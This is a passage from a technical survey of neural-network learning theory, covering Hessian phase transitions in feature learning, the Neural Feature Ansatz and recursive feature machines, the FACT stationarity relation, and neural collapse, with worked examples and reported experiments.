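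*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that strong label noise can create a large gap between efficient algorithms and exhaustive search even when the exponents are favourable. In networks whose labels add up several features, the same mechanism delays the point at which a learner can tell the features apart.

### Easy and hard directions

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) calculate a constant in front of the power of d, which exponents alone don't give. Their result is for full-batch gradient descent that trains only the input weights of a two-layer network. They let n and d grow with a fixed ratio δ = n/d, the number of samples per dimension.

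The analysis splits the hidden subspace into easy and hard directions. A set of directions is hard if the average projection of x onto it is zero given the label and the projections onto all the other hidden directions. The hard subspace is the largest such set, and the hidden directions perpendicular to it are easy. A single hidden direction is easy if the link function is z³ − 3z and hard if it is z². Both kinds can occur together. For example, if y depends symmetrically on z₁ and z₂, then typically z₁ + z₂ is easy and z₁ − z₂ is hard.

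Dandi and colleagues showed that, under conditions on the width, step size and activation, a network partly learns the easy directions within a number of steps that does not grow with d. Montanari and Wang later proved that the weights remain asymptotically perpendicular to the hard directions for any such fixed number of steps. Their proof uses Celentano, Cheng and Montanari's version of dynamical mean-field theory, which is rigorous for Gaussian data. During these steps, the network still fits some of the noise-like detail in its training examples, even if every direction is hard.

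### A transition in the Hessian

When the gradient has become small, movement depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. An eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue is a direction along which the loss curves downwards, so a small displacement in that direction grows. For a network with one neuron and output weight 1, the Hessian is

(1/n) Σᵢ cᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, with cᵢ = ℓ″σ′² + ℓ′σ″,

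where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are derivatives of the loss on example i with respect to the output.

In phase retrieval, the single-index model with y = z², this matrix can reveal θ. Examples with large labels have large projections on θ, positive or negative. An untrained neuron's output on these examples is too small, so ℓ′ is negative, and if the activation is convex, cᵢ is also negative. These examples therefore lower the curvature along θ more than along other directions. With few samples per dimension, random variation among the examples hides this effect.

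Montanari and Wang proved that the change is sharp. Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues fill a continuous range that their equations determine. Above a threshold value of δ, a negative eigenvalue separates from the bottom of this range, and its eigenvector's correlation with the hard subspace does not vanish as d grows. Below the threshold, no eigenvector at the bottom of the spectrum has such a correlation. The proof is difficult mainly because the weights depend on the same examples that define the Hessian. Conditioning on the path of the weights solves this, because the rest of the data is still independent Gaussian noise, apart from a low-rank correction.

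The result covers a single neuron, or many neurons if the width grows after n and d. It assumes a smooth activation and a loss with bounded derivatives, such as the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

The formula also explains why a network can need more data than the best algorithm does. A spectral method estimates θ from the leading eigenvector of (1/n) Σᵢ T(yᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ, where T is a function chosen in advance. Gradient descent near a saddle does something similar, but the loss, activation and earlier training fix its coefficients cᵢ, which are generally not the best choice.

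For phase retrieval, the optimal T achieves weak recovery above δ = 0.5, and no method can do so below that value. For models with several hidden directions, Montanari and Wang listed whether an optimal spectral method exists as an open problem in February 2026. Krzakala and colleagues solved it that August by letting T return a matrix instead of a number. Their method reaches the threshold derived from approximate message passing, an iterative estimation algorithm, without needing the initial hint about the directions that this algorithm requires.

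### From the Hessian to training

Montanari and Wang calculated the threshold for one neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, trained on phase retrieval with the Huber loss. The threshold is about 4.35 samples per dimension at initialisation, 5.85 after ten steps, and about 6.0 when extrapolated to long times. The last value is twelve times the algorithmic threshold of 0.5. For d = 4,000, the two thresholds correspond to 24,000 and 2,000 examples. The rise during training means that fitting the examples makes the hidden direction harder to detect in the Hessian.

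The proof stops before the neuron learns θ. It covers the Hessian after any fixed number of steps as n and d grow, and the theorem about the long-time limit of the threshold also assumes that the mean-field equations converge. The hypothesis that this limit determines whether gradient descent eventually finds the hard directions rests on a heuristic argument. After the early steps, the weights still have a chance correlation of about 1/√d with the hard directions. If the Hessian has an informative negative eigenvalue, this correlation should grow exponentially and reach a constant size after a number of steps proportional to log d. The theorems do not cover times that grow with d, and they do not rule out a change in the Hessian along the way.

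Simulations support the hypothesis. Montanari and Wang ran 60 trials for each combination of dimension and sample size, with d between 1,000 and 4,000 and at most about 1,000 training steps. A trial succeeded if the final correlation with θ was at least 0.5. The success rate rose from near zero to near one around δ = 6. With a different activation, roughly quadratic near zero, the transition occurred at the predicted threshold of 3.6. Starting the GeLU neuron from the optimal spectral estimate instead of random weights reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of about five, so much of the gap comes from the search rather than from what the neuron can represent.

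These tests are less informative about larger networks. A network with five GeLU neurons succeeded from about δ = 3.5, but the theory gives no prediction for networks with only a few neurons. Its prediction for wide networks was not tested because that would have taken too much computation. Finite dimension also blurs the transition: because log d is small, a network may escape along an informative direction while the threshold is still below its long-time value.

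The same two stages produce a form of grokking, which researchers first reported in networks trained on arithmetic. In a single run with d = 5,000 and δ = 17.5, the training loss fell first, while the test loss and the correlation with θ barely changed. After about 80 steps the neuron aligned with θ, and the gap between training and test loss closed.

Further runs varied δ, the number of samples per dimension. At δ = 5, below the threshold, the neuron never aligned. At δ = 10 it aligned after about 300 steps, and at δ = 15 after about 100. At δ = 50, learning was fast and the gap was negligible from the start. The delay near the threshold fits the theory, because the informative eigenvalue has barely separated from the rest there.

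The first run only partly matches grokking seen elsewhere. It reproduces the late appearance of a feature and the sudden closing of the generalisation gap, but both losses levelled off at about 0.6, so the neuron neither fitted its training data fully nor predicted new labels accurately. A single GeLU neuron cannot represent z² well because it responds mainly to one sign of its input.

### Inputs with unequal variances

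All of these theorems rely on inputs that vary equally in every direction. If Gaussian inputs instead have a known, invertible covariance Σ, multiplying each input by Σ^(−1/2) restores the original model, with the hidden direction along Σ^(1/2)θ. The exponents then apply unchanged to an algorithm that whitens its inputs in this way.

Gradient descent on the raw inputs first turns towards Σθ instead of θ, as in linear networks, unless the average slope of the link function is zero.

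Unequal variances can also help. In a spiked covariance, one direction has variance 1 + κ and the others have variance 1. If that direction is θ, the projections w·x and θ·x have a correlation of about m√(1 + κ) when κm² is small. For d = 1,000 and κ = 99, a random neuron starts with a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.03. With information exponent 3 and a neuron that rescales its input to unit variance, the initial pull towards θ is about a thousand times stronger. A spike in a direction that does not affect the label has the opposite effect, since it adds irrelevant variation to w·x.

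However, when the inputs have a strong spike along θ, recovering θ is weaker evidence of feature learning, because the leading principal component of the inputs reveals θ without any labels. Similarly, Ba and colleagues cite a result that even fixed random features can fit a nonlinear target when the inputs have a sufficiently large low-rank shift.

Tsiolis and colleagues list several analyses of spiked covariances, and one that extends the computational lower bounds to any rotationally symmetric input distribution. No comparable result exists for the sharp constants. Montanari and Wang leave inputs with unequal variances as an open problem, including how structure in the inputs interacts with structure in the labels.

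## The Neural Feature Ansatz and attempts to derive it

The theorems on Gaussian data describe how a network finds directions that a theorist has built into the labels. For photographs or medical records, nobody knows the right directions in advance, so a more general law would have to use quantities that can be measured on any trained network. The Neural Feature Ansatz (NFA) is a proposed law of this kind that relates a layer's weights to the sensitivity of the network's output. An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer, judged by its consequences.

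### Weights and sensitivities

One can write a network with a single output and first-layer weights W as f(x) = g(Wx), where g stands for all the later layers. In this section ∇f(x) means the gradient with respect to the input, not the weights, so it lists how fast the output changes with each input coordinate. The average gradient outer product is

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the n training inputs. For a unit vector z, the number zᵀ(AGOP)z is the average squared slope of f in the direction z. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

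Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² and the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient is (2x₁, 0), so the AGOP has a 4 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. If instead f = (x₁ + x₂)², all four entries equal 8, and the only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue points along (1, 1).

The other side of the law is the matrix WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are the total squared weights on each input coordinate, and its leading eigenvectors are the directions that the layer amplifies most. The NFA states that after training

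WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)^α

for some power α > 0. Raising a symmetric matrix to a power changes its eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors. For f = x₁² the law therefore predicts that every weight on x₂ is zero. The same statement applies to a deeper layer if one replaces x with that layer's incoming activations.

In a multi-index model, the gradient of the target always lies in the hidden subspace. If a network has learned the target's gradient as well as its values, the NFA implies that its first-layer weights lie in that subspace too. The AGOP depends only on the function the network computes. Many weight matrices can give the same function, so the NFA is a claim about which of them training produces, and it does not follow from algebra alone.

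### Measurements on trained networks

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues proposed the law with α = 1 in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). They trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. For networks that classified photographs of faces by attributes such as smiling or wearing a necktie, the first-layer correlation was between 0.970 and 0.998. In the deeper layers of one face network, it was above 0.78. The expanded version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models* (2024), added evidence from convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers.

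Some choices in the tabular experiments favoured the law. Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first layer with weights near zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) used larger initial weights and found that the correlation was lower without this subtraction, especially early in training and in the deeper layers of a convolutional network and a small GPT-style language model.

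The scores should also be compared with their values before training, which can already be high. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, measured the cosine similarity of the two matrices, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of their Frobenius norms. In one five-layer linear network, it rose from 0.915 to 1.000 during training. Simon and colleagues call the law "heuristic and inexact", but note that it often predicts the leading eigenvectors of WᵀW with striking accuracy.

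Those eigenvectors can show which parts of the input a network relies on. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, and it was right on 90.79% of test images. The diagonals of both matrices were largest on pixels around the eyes. When they replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, accuracy fell by 3.66%. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27.22%, to slightly above chance.

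### What follows from one gradient step

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proved the law in several restricted settings. Suppose that training changes only W, which starts at zero, while g stays fixed with g(0) = 0 and a non-zero gradient v at zero. With the squared loss, one step of size η gives

W = ηvuᵀ, where u = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = Wᵀ∇g(Wx), so every input gradient is a multiple of u. Both WᵀW and the AGOP are then multiples of uuᵀ, so they are proportional to each other, as the NFA states. The same reasoning covers any number of steps on a single training example. For two-layer linear networks of infinite width, the NFA holds for any number of steps if only the first layer is trained, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues verified it for two steps if both layers are trained.

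These results cannot determine α because W has rank one in each of them, and a rank-one matrix of the form uuᵀ is proportional to all of its powers. Rank one also means that the network has learned only one direction. After a single step, that direction is u, whose average is zero for a parity of two or more uniform bits and for the link z³ − 3z.

Another of their theorems covers deep ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs. If the later layers are infinitely wide and have random weights, the AGOP averaged over those weights is exactly proportional to WᵀW. The theorem holds for any matrix W, so it applies both before and after training, provided the later layers stay random. It therefore does not explain how training shapes W.

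### The recursive feature machine

If sensitivity is enough to identify good features, then a method with no layers should be able to learn features from it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built such a method, the recursive feature machine (RFM). It is kernel regression with a kernel that changes between rounds:

K_M(x, z) = exp(−γ√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))).

Here γ controls how fast similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M determines how much each input direction contributes to the distance. The algorithm has five steps:

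1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally.
2. Compute the kernel matrix **K** for all pairs of training inputs and solve **K**c = y for the coefficients c.
3. Form the predictor f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢK_M(xᵢ, x).
4. Compute the gradient of f with respect to x at every training input, average the outer products, and use this AGOP as the new M.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

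Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary kernel regression, and all the feature learning happens in step 4. For the target x₁², a reasonable first predictor is more sensitive to x₁ than to x₂. The new M then gives x₁ more influence on the distance, so irrelevant variation in x₂ affects the next predictor less. The method needs no backpropagation because it has no layers, and the gradient in step 4 comes from differentiating an explicit formula.

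On the 121 tabular tasks, RFMs averaged 85.37% accuracy, compared with 83.76% for the same kernel with M fixed at the identity, 82.70% for a fixed tangent kernel, and 79.37% for neural networks. The learned M also resembles WᵀW in the first layer of a trained network. On 12 face-classification tasks, the leading eigenvectors of the two matrices had a correlation above 0.99.

This shows that the AGOP suffices to produce useful features. It is weaker evidence that networks rely on the same mechanism, because two accurate models of the same target often have similar gradients however they learned it. Their gradients can also differ greatly, as in an example by Tansley and colleagues. The function x₂ approximates x₂ + cos(100x₁)/10 to within 0.1 everywhere, but the slope of the second function along x₁ is as large as 10. If x₁ is uniform between −π and π, the cosine similarity of the two AGOPs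 is only 0.02.

### Why gradient descent aligns the two matrices

Beaglehole and colleagues start from an exact decomposition. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's output Wxᵢ, and let K be the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the data. Since ∇f(xᵢ) = Wᵀgᵢ,

AGOP = WᵀKW.

If K is a multiple of the identity, the NFA with α = 1 is trivially true. Random later layers produce such a K on average, which is why the theorem for deep ReLU networks holds for any W.

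After training, K can be far from the identity. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on Gaussian inputs with the target x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁. The eigenvalues of K had a standard deviation 5.9 times their mean, yet the similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP was 0.93. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the similarity fell to 0.53. More than half of the original similarity therefore required no alignment between K and W, and the rest came from their directions being related.

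That relation may come from the update rule. Each gradient step adds to W a sum of terms proportional to rᵢgᵢxᵢᵀ, where rᵢ is the error on example i, so the changes in W are built from the same vectors gᵢ as K. To isolate this effect, Beaglehole and colleagues computed both matrices from the accumulated change in W instead of W itself. The similarity was then close to 1 from early in training, in fully connected, convolutional and attention layers. The similarity computed from W itself rose towards the same value as the accumulated change outgrew the initial weights.

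They also designed an optimiser that rescales each layer's gradient to strengthen the effect, which greatly increased the NFA correlation. This intervention is stronger evidence for the causal account than the measurements alone. The proof shows only that the two matrices start to change in the same way, in particular high-dimensional settings such as inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. It does not cover the rest of training.

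### The exponent in linear networks

For linear networks the power α can be calculated exactly. Gradient flow keeps the layers balanced if they start that way, with W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ and so on up the network. The gradient of a linear network is the same at every input, so with two layers

AGOP = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

With three layers, the same substitution turns W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ(W₃ᵀW₃)W₂W₁ first into W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)²W₁ and then into (W₁ᵀW₁)³. Tansley and colleagues proved that, for L layers, W₁ᵀW₁ equals the AGOP to the power 1/L throughout training.

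The example of the four animals and plants from the section on linear networks shows the effect of depth. The task has modes of strength 4 and 1, so a trained network has an AGOP with eigenvalues 16 and 1. In a balanced two-layer network, the eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁ are 4 and 1, but in a balanced four-layer network they are 2 and 1. The strong feature stands out less in the first layer of the deeper network because its amplification is spread over more layers.

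Networks rarely start balanced, but Kobayashi and colleagues showed that weight decay of strength λ shrinks the imbalance in proportion to e^(−2λt). Tansley and colleagues used this result to prove that, with weight decay, the law holds in the long run from any initialization. In their experiments with stochastic gradient descent on linear layers followed by a single ReLU layer, the similarity peaked at α = 1/L when the initialization was balanced, and otherwise only with enough weight decay. Deeper networks took longer to align.

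With ReLU neurons, the NFA can fail even when the network fits the target perfectly. One example is the target ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs equally likely to fall in each quadrant. Each component of the gradient equals 1 with probability ½, and both equal 1 with probability ¼. The AGOP therefore has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ off it, and its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). A network with two neurons and no biases can compute this target only if its weight vectors lie along the axes, which makes WᵀW diagonal. No positive power of the AGOP is diagonal, so the NFA fails for every α > 0.

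The standard scores would be high despite this failure. If WᵀW is the identity, its cosine similarity to the AGOP is 0.89. The Pearson correlation, which subtracts the mean of the entries first, is exactly 1, because the matrices differ only by a scale factor and a constant added to every entry.

Tansley and colleagues point out that adding a third neuron with input weights (1, 1) and output weight zero would make the law hold exactly with α = 1. This neuron would not affect the output, and weight decay would shrink its input weights toward zero.

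### A relation from the zero-gradient condition

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) proves a relation that holds for nonlinear networks as well. The theorem, called FACT, requires only weight decay and a stationary point, and it applies to any weight matrix that multiplies a vector of activations.

Let hᵢ be the activations entering the layer on example i, and let δᵢ be the gradient of the loss on that example with respect to the layer's output Whᵢ. The training objective is the average loss plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. At a stationary point its gradient with respect to W is zero:

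λW + (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢhᵢᵀ = 0.

Multiplying from the left by Wᵀ gives

λWᵀW + (1/n) Σᵢ (Wᵀδᵢ)hᵢᵀ = 0.

By the chain rule, Wᵀδᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input hᵢ. Calling this vector qᵢ and rearranging,

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ qᵢhᵢᵀ.

The right-hand side is the FACT matrix. FACT multiplies loss gradients by activations, whereas the AGOP multiplies output gradients by one another. The relation is an equality, with no unknown constant and no exponent to choose.

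The network f(x) = abx, trained on the single example x = 1 with label 4, provides a check. With λ = 0.1, training from small positive weights ends with a = b and ab = 3.9, because weight decay stops the fit slightly short of the label. For the weight b, the loss gradient with respect to the input is −0.1 × 3.9. Dividing by −λ gives 3.9, which equals b². The remaining error is proportional to λ, so the right-hand side stays bounded when λ is small.

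In a linear network, FACT also implies the NFA. Multiplying the zero-gradient condition by Wᵀ from the right instead of the left gives a similar formula for WWᵀ. For two neighbouring linear layers, the output of the first is the input of the second, so W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ have the same formula. The layers are therefore balanced, which gives the NFA with exponent 1/L.

For nonlinear models the link is looser. Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared the two relations in RFMs whose kernel depends only on the inner product xᵀMx′. In these models, the AGOP and the product FACT·M sum the same terms, one for each pair of training examples, but with different coefficients. Both coefficients measure how similar the two examples are. These coefficients were nearly proportional in a run on modular addition (R² = 0.987). At a fixed point M equals FACT, so FACT·M equals M². If the AGOP is proportional to this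 product, M is proportional to the AGOP's square root, the power most experiments use. The argument explains why the NFA can hold approximately, but it depends on the two similarity measures agreeing, and the evidence for that comes from one task.

### Tests on images, tables and parities

Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the training loss on a batch fell to 0.001. The conference version of their paper, *FACT*, reports these correlations with WᵀW in the first layer. The FACT matrix may not be symmetric away from a stationary point, so the table includes a symmetrised version.

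| Training set | Weight decay | FACT | Symmetrised FACT | Square root of AGOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.890 | 0.956 | 0.899 |
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.001 | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.793 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.896 | 0.943 | 0.722 |

FACT is a theorem, so a correlation below 1 shows that training stopped before the gradient reached zero, whereas for the NFA it may also mean that the law is only approximate. A variant that replaces output gradients with loss gradients, which Ziyin and colleagues derived from gradient noise, scored about the same as the AGOP.

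An RFM can also use the symmetrised FACT matrix instead of the AGOP in the step 4 update. On 120 tabular data sets, average accuracy was 85.22% with FACT and 85.10% with the AGOP, compared with 83.71% for the same kernel without feature learning. Feature learning improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, but the 0.12-point difference between FACT and the AGOP is too small to show which works better.

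The parity experiments are a harder test of feature learning. The inputs were 50 uniform random bits, and the label was the parity of two, three or four of them. Both versions of the RFM found the relevant bits within five rounds and learned very similar matrices, using 500 examples for two bits, 5,000 for three and 50,000 for four.

A fixed kernel could not have done this for four bits. Kernel regression on 50,000 examples combines 50,000 functions that do not depend on the labels. There are 230,300 sets of four positions, so by the Parseval bound these functions can capture, on average over those sets, at most 22% of the parity's squared size. The rest has to come from the later rounds, which use updated kernels. With 25,000 examples, the FACT version improved abruptly after a period of little progress, much as a network with one hidden layer did on the same task.

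### A data set that separates the two relations

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a case where the NFA fails badly in a trained network. The network has four inputs, at least seven hidden neurons and a quadratic activation, so f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼ·x)². With a small probability p, each coordinate of the input is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Otherwise the input is always (1, 1, 0, 0). The target is

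y = τx₁x₂ + x₃x₄,

where τ is small.

The gradient of the target is (τx₂, τx₁, x₄, x₃). At the common input (1, 1, 0, 0) it equals (τ, τ, 0, 0), where the last two entries are zero because x₃x₄ is flat there. The AGOP averages over all inputs, and nearly all of them are (1, 1, 0, 0), so its largest entries belong to x₁ and x₂.

The weights depend instead on what the network has to compute. The rare inputs determine the coefficients of both products, and if λ is much smaller than p, fitting them lowers the loss by more than it raises the weight decay penalty. The network can compute x₃x₄ as the difference of two squares, ¼(x₃ + x₄)² − ¼(x₃ − x₄)², and likewise for x₁x₂. With the smallest possible weights, the squared input weights for a product with coefficient c are proportional to c^(2/3). The product x₃x₄ therefore needs much larger weights than τx₁x₂, even though it rarely matters.

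For τ = 0.02 and p = 0.00001, an exact fit with the smallest weights would give these diagonal entries:

| Input coordinates | AGOP | WᵀW |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.0004 | 0.06 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0.000017 | 0.79 |

The cosine similarity of the two full matrices would be about 0.08. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a ten-neuron network on this problem for a million steps, with λ = 0.00001. The measured similarity to WᵀW was below 0.068 for the AGOP and 0.994 for FACT. They also proved that for any power of the AGOP, a suitable choice of p, τ and λ makes the similarity arbitrarily small at every global minimum of the training objective.

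A data set where one input makes up 99.999% of the examples is very unlike natural data, so the theorem does not conflict with the high correlations on face images and tabular data. A milder version of the problem seems plausible when a feature matters for only a few inputs, in which case the AGOP would understate the network's weight on that feature.

### Limits of a stationarity condition

FACT holds in this example because it assumes so little, but having so few assumptions also limits what it can explain. The formula divides by λ, so it is undefined without weight decay. Boix-Adsera and colleagues suggest that computing the matrix from the network's tangent kernel might avoid this, but they have not worked out this approach for networks.

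FACT also describes only the end of training. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between FACT and WᵀW was low for most of the run and rose sharply when the network had nearly fitted its training data, after the features had already formed. The RFM based on FACT has a related weakness on parities, where it becomes unstable if the rounds continue after it has found the solution.

Most importantly, every stationary point satisfies the equation. In the network f(x) = abx, a = b = 0 satisfies it because both sides are zero, and so does the trained solution. A network trained to convergence on shuffled labels would satisfy it too. The loss gradients and activations on the right-hand side depend on the weights, so one cannot compute WᵀW from the data alone. Predicting which features a network will learn still requires knowing which stationary point it reaches, and that depends on the initial weights and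 the path of training.

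## Alignment within layers at the end of training

Measurements of image classifiers point to a much more specific end state than FACT does. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. They found that the activations of the last hidden layer settled into a simple geometric pattern, which they named neural collapse.

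They used three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven data sets, each with the same number of images per class. Of the 480 networks they trained, they analysed 21, one for each combination, choosing the learning rate with the best final test accuracy. Let μ_c be the average activation over the training images of class c, minus the average over all classes. As training continued, the networks approached four properties:

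| Property | General statement | With three classes |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Activations no longer vary within a class | Every training image of a class lands on the same point |
| NC2 | The class means μ_c have equal lengths and equal angles between them, as large as possible | Three arrows in a plane, 120° apart |
| NC3 | The last layer's weight vector for each class is proportional to μ_c | The weight vectors are the same three arrows, up to scale |
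| NC4 | The network chooses the class with the nearest mean | The plane splits into three equal wedges |

The angle in NC2 follows from the centring. If C unit vectors sum to zero and every pair has the same cosine q, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)q = 0, so q = −1/(C − 1). For three classes, q is −½ and the angle is 120°. For ten classes the angle is about 96°, and for a thousand it is almost a right angle. The endpoints of the vectors form a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle.

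Papyan and colleagues proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the last layer is optimal for the activations it receives. NC4, for example, holds because |h − μ_c|² = |h|² + |μ_c|² − 2μ_c·h, so when all the means have the same length, the class with the highest score μ_c·h also has the nearest mean. A theory therefore has to explain only NC1 and NC2.

Collapse is a weaker guide to accuracy on new images. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 networks. The median change was 0.35 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 2.7 points for DenseNet on ImageNet. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on the training data goes with worse test performance, both on the original task and on new ones.

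### Features as free variables

Most explanations of collapse use the unconstrained-features model, which Mixon, Parshall and Pi introduced in 2020. It discards the inputs and all the layers before the last, and treats the activation hᵢ of each training example as a free variable. Training then minimises

average of ℓ(Whᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ₁/2)‖W‖² + (λ₂/2) Σᵢ |hᵢ|²,

where ℓ is the loss and W is the last layer's weight matrix. The justification is that a large enough network could produce any activations at all.

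For the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, the proof that collapse is optimal has four steps:

1. For fixed W, each hᵢ appears only in its own loss term and its own penalty. Their sum is strictly convex in hᵢ and identical for all examples of a class, so these examples share one best activation. This is NC1.
2. The loss now depends on the margins (w_c − w_c′)·μ_c, the amounts by which the correct class c outscores each other class c′. It is a strictly convex function of them, so for a given average margin it is lowest when all margins are equal.
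3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average margin is largest, for a given total size of weights and activations, when each w_c is proportional to μ_c. This is NC3.
4. Equal margins then mean that |μ_c|² − μ_c·μ_c′ is the same for every ordered pair of classes. Swapping c and c′ shows that all lengths are equal, and therefore all angles too. This is NC2.

The activations need at least C − 1 dimensions, and the penalties must be weak enough that setting everything to zero is not optimal. Simon and colleagues think this explains neural collapse for cross-entropy with slight weight decay, but they consider the explanations of the NFA partial.

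The argument does not depend on the inputs, so it predicts the same geometry for correctly labelled photographs and for noise with random labels. The penalty on hᵢ is a proxy for the size of the weights needed to produce the activations, but in a real network that size depends on the data. For instance, separating two nearly identical images with different labels requires large weights. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, call this neglect of the data the model's major drawback.

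### A proof for networks trained from end to end

Jacot and colleagues studied complete networks whose last two or more layers are linear, trained on the squared loss with weight decay. Their proof of NC1 requires that the network nearly fits the labels and that neighbouring linear layers are balanced, as in deep linear networks. For the last layer W and the layer V before it, balance means WᵀW ≈ VVᵀ. When the network nearly fits the labels, its output is nearly the same for all examples of a class, so the activations entering W can differ within a class only in directions that W maps to zero. Balance implies that V produces almost no output in those directions, so the activations vary little within a class.

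As in purely linear networks, weight decay of strength λ balances the linear layers by shrinking any imbalance in proportion to e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1, the imbalance falls by a factor of e every 10,000 steps, or about 26 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Training in the theorem therefore has two phases: the loss falls to order λ in a time of order log(1/λ), and then the linear layers become balanced over a much longer time of order 1/λ. This agrees with the observation that collapse continues after the training error has reached zero.

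The theorem applies to gradient descent from initialisation, but its conditions are restrictive. The first hidden layer needs at least as many neurons as training examples, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10. Widths must not increase from the second layer on. The activation must be smooth with a slope bounded away from zero, which excludes ReLU. One initialisation that meets the conditions has small weights in the second layer and large weights elsewhere.

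NC2 and NC3 require more linear layers. Because these networks have no biases, the uncentred class means in NC2 should be perpendicular instead of forming a simplex. Let κ be the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest non-zero one. For m balanced linear layers, the κ of the last layer is the κ of their product raised to the power 1/m. If the product has κ = 16, the last layer has κ = 2 when m = 4 and about 1.2 when m = 16. As long as the κ of the product stays bounded, the κ of the last layer approaches 1 as m grows, and the class means become closer to perpendicular. Jacot and colleagues established such bounds only near global minima and for solutions that remain stable at large learning rates. In their experiments, additional linear layers improved NC2 but had little effect on NC1.

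### Solutions with fewer dimensions

Collapse can extend to earlier layers. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) credits Rangamani and colleagues with the first empirical study of this "deep" neural collapse, in which NC1 also held in intermediate layers. The proof that collapse is optimal extends only partly to this setting. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) studied a model with L weight layers after the free features, ReLUs between those layers, and a penalty on the size of every matrix. With the squared loss, collapse in all layers is optimal for two classes or for L = 2. They proved that another solution has a lower loss when L = 3 and there are at least ten classes, or when L ≥ 4 and there are at least six.

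The advantage comes from how weight decay acts on a product of matrices. The smallest total squared weight needed to build a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂, … from L factors is L times the sum of sₖ^(2/L). For a matrix with ten singular values of 1 and another with five singular values of 4, the sums are 10 and 20 when L = 2, but 10 and about 7 when L = 8. In a deep product, the number of directions with nonzero singular values matters more than the size of those values. Deep neural collapse uses one direction per class, so weight decay penalizes it heavily.

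For ten classes, the better solution uses five features. Five features form ten pairs, so each class can activate its own, and the class means span five dimensions instead of ten. Each neuron in the last hidden layer corresponds to one pair and gives weight −1 to that pair's features and +1 to the other three. Up to scale, its input is 2 for the three classes that share no feature with its pair, and 0 or −2 for the others. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which makes the ten class means linearly independent again, so the last layer can fit the labels.

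Gradient descent can find low-rank solutions in real networks. Súkeník and colleagues attached five fully connected layers to a ResNet and trained it with strong weight decay. In the third of these layers, the class means had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST, where deep collapse would give 10. One MNIST run reproduced the five-feature solution. NC1 is compatible with low rank and held in all their experiments. In simulations of the free-features model, weak weight decay and wide layers often led to deep collapse despite its higher loss.

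These results concern the squared loss, but Garrod and Keating (2024) proved in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* that deep collapse is not generally optimal for cross-entropy either. They attribute its frequent appearance to the shape of the loss surface, where it is more prevalent than other critical configurations, rather than to optimality.

### Residual networks and transformers

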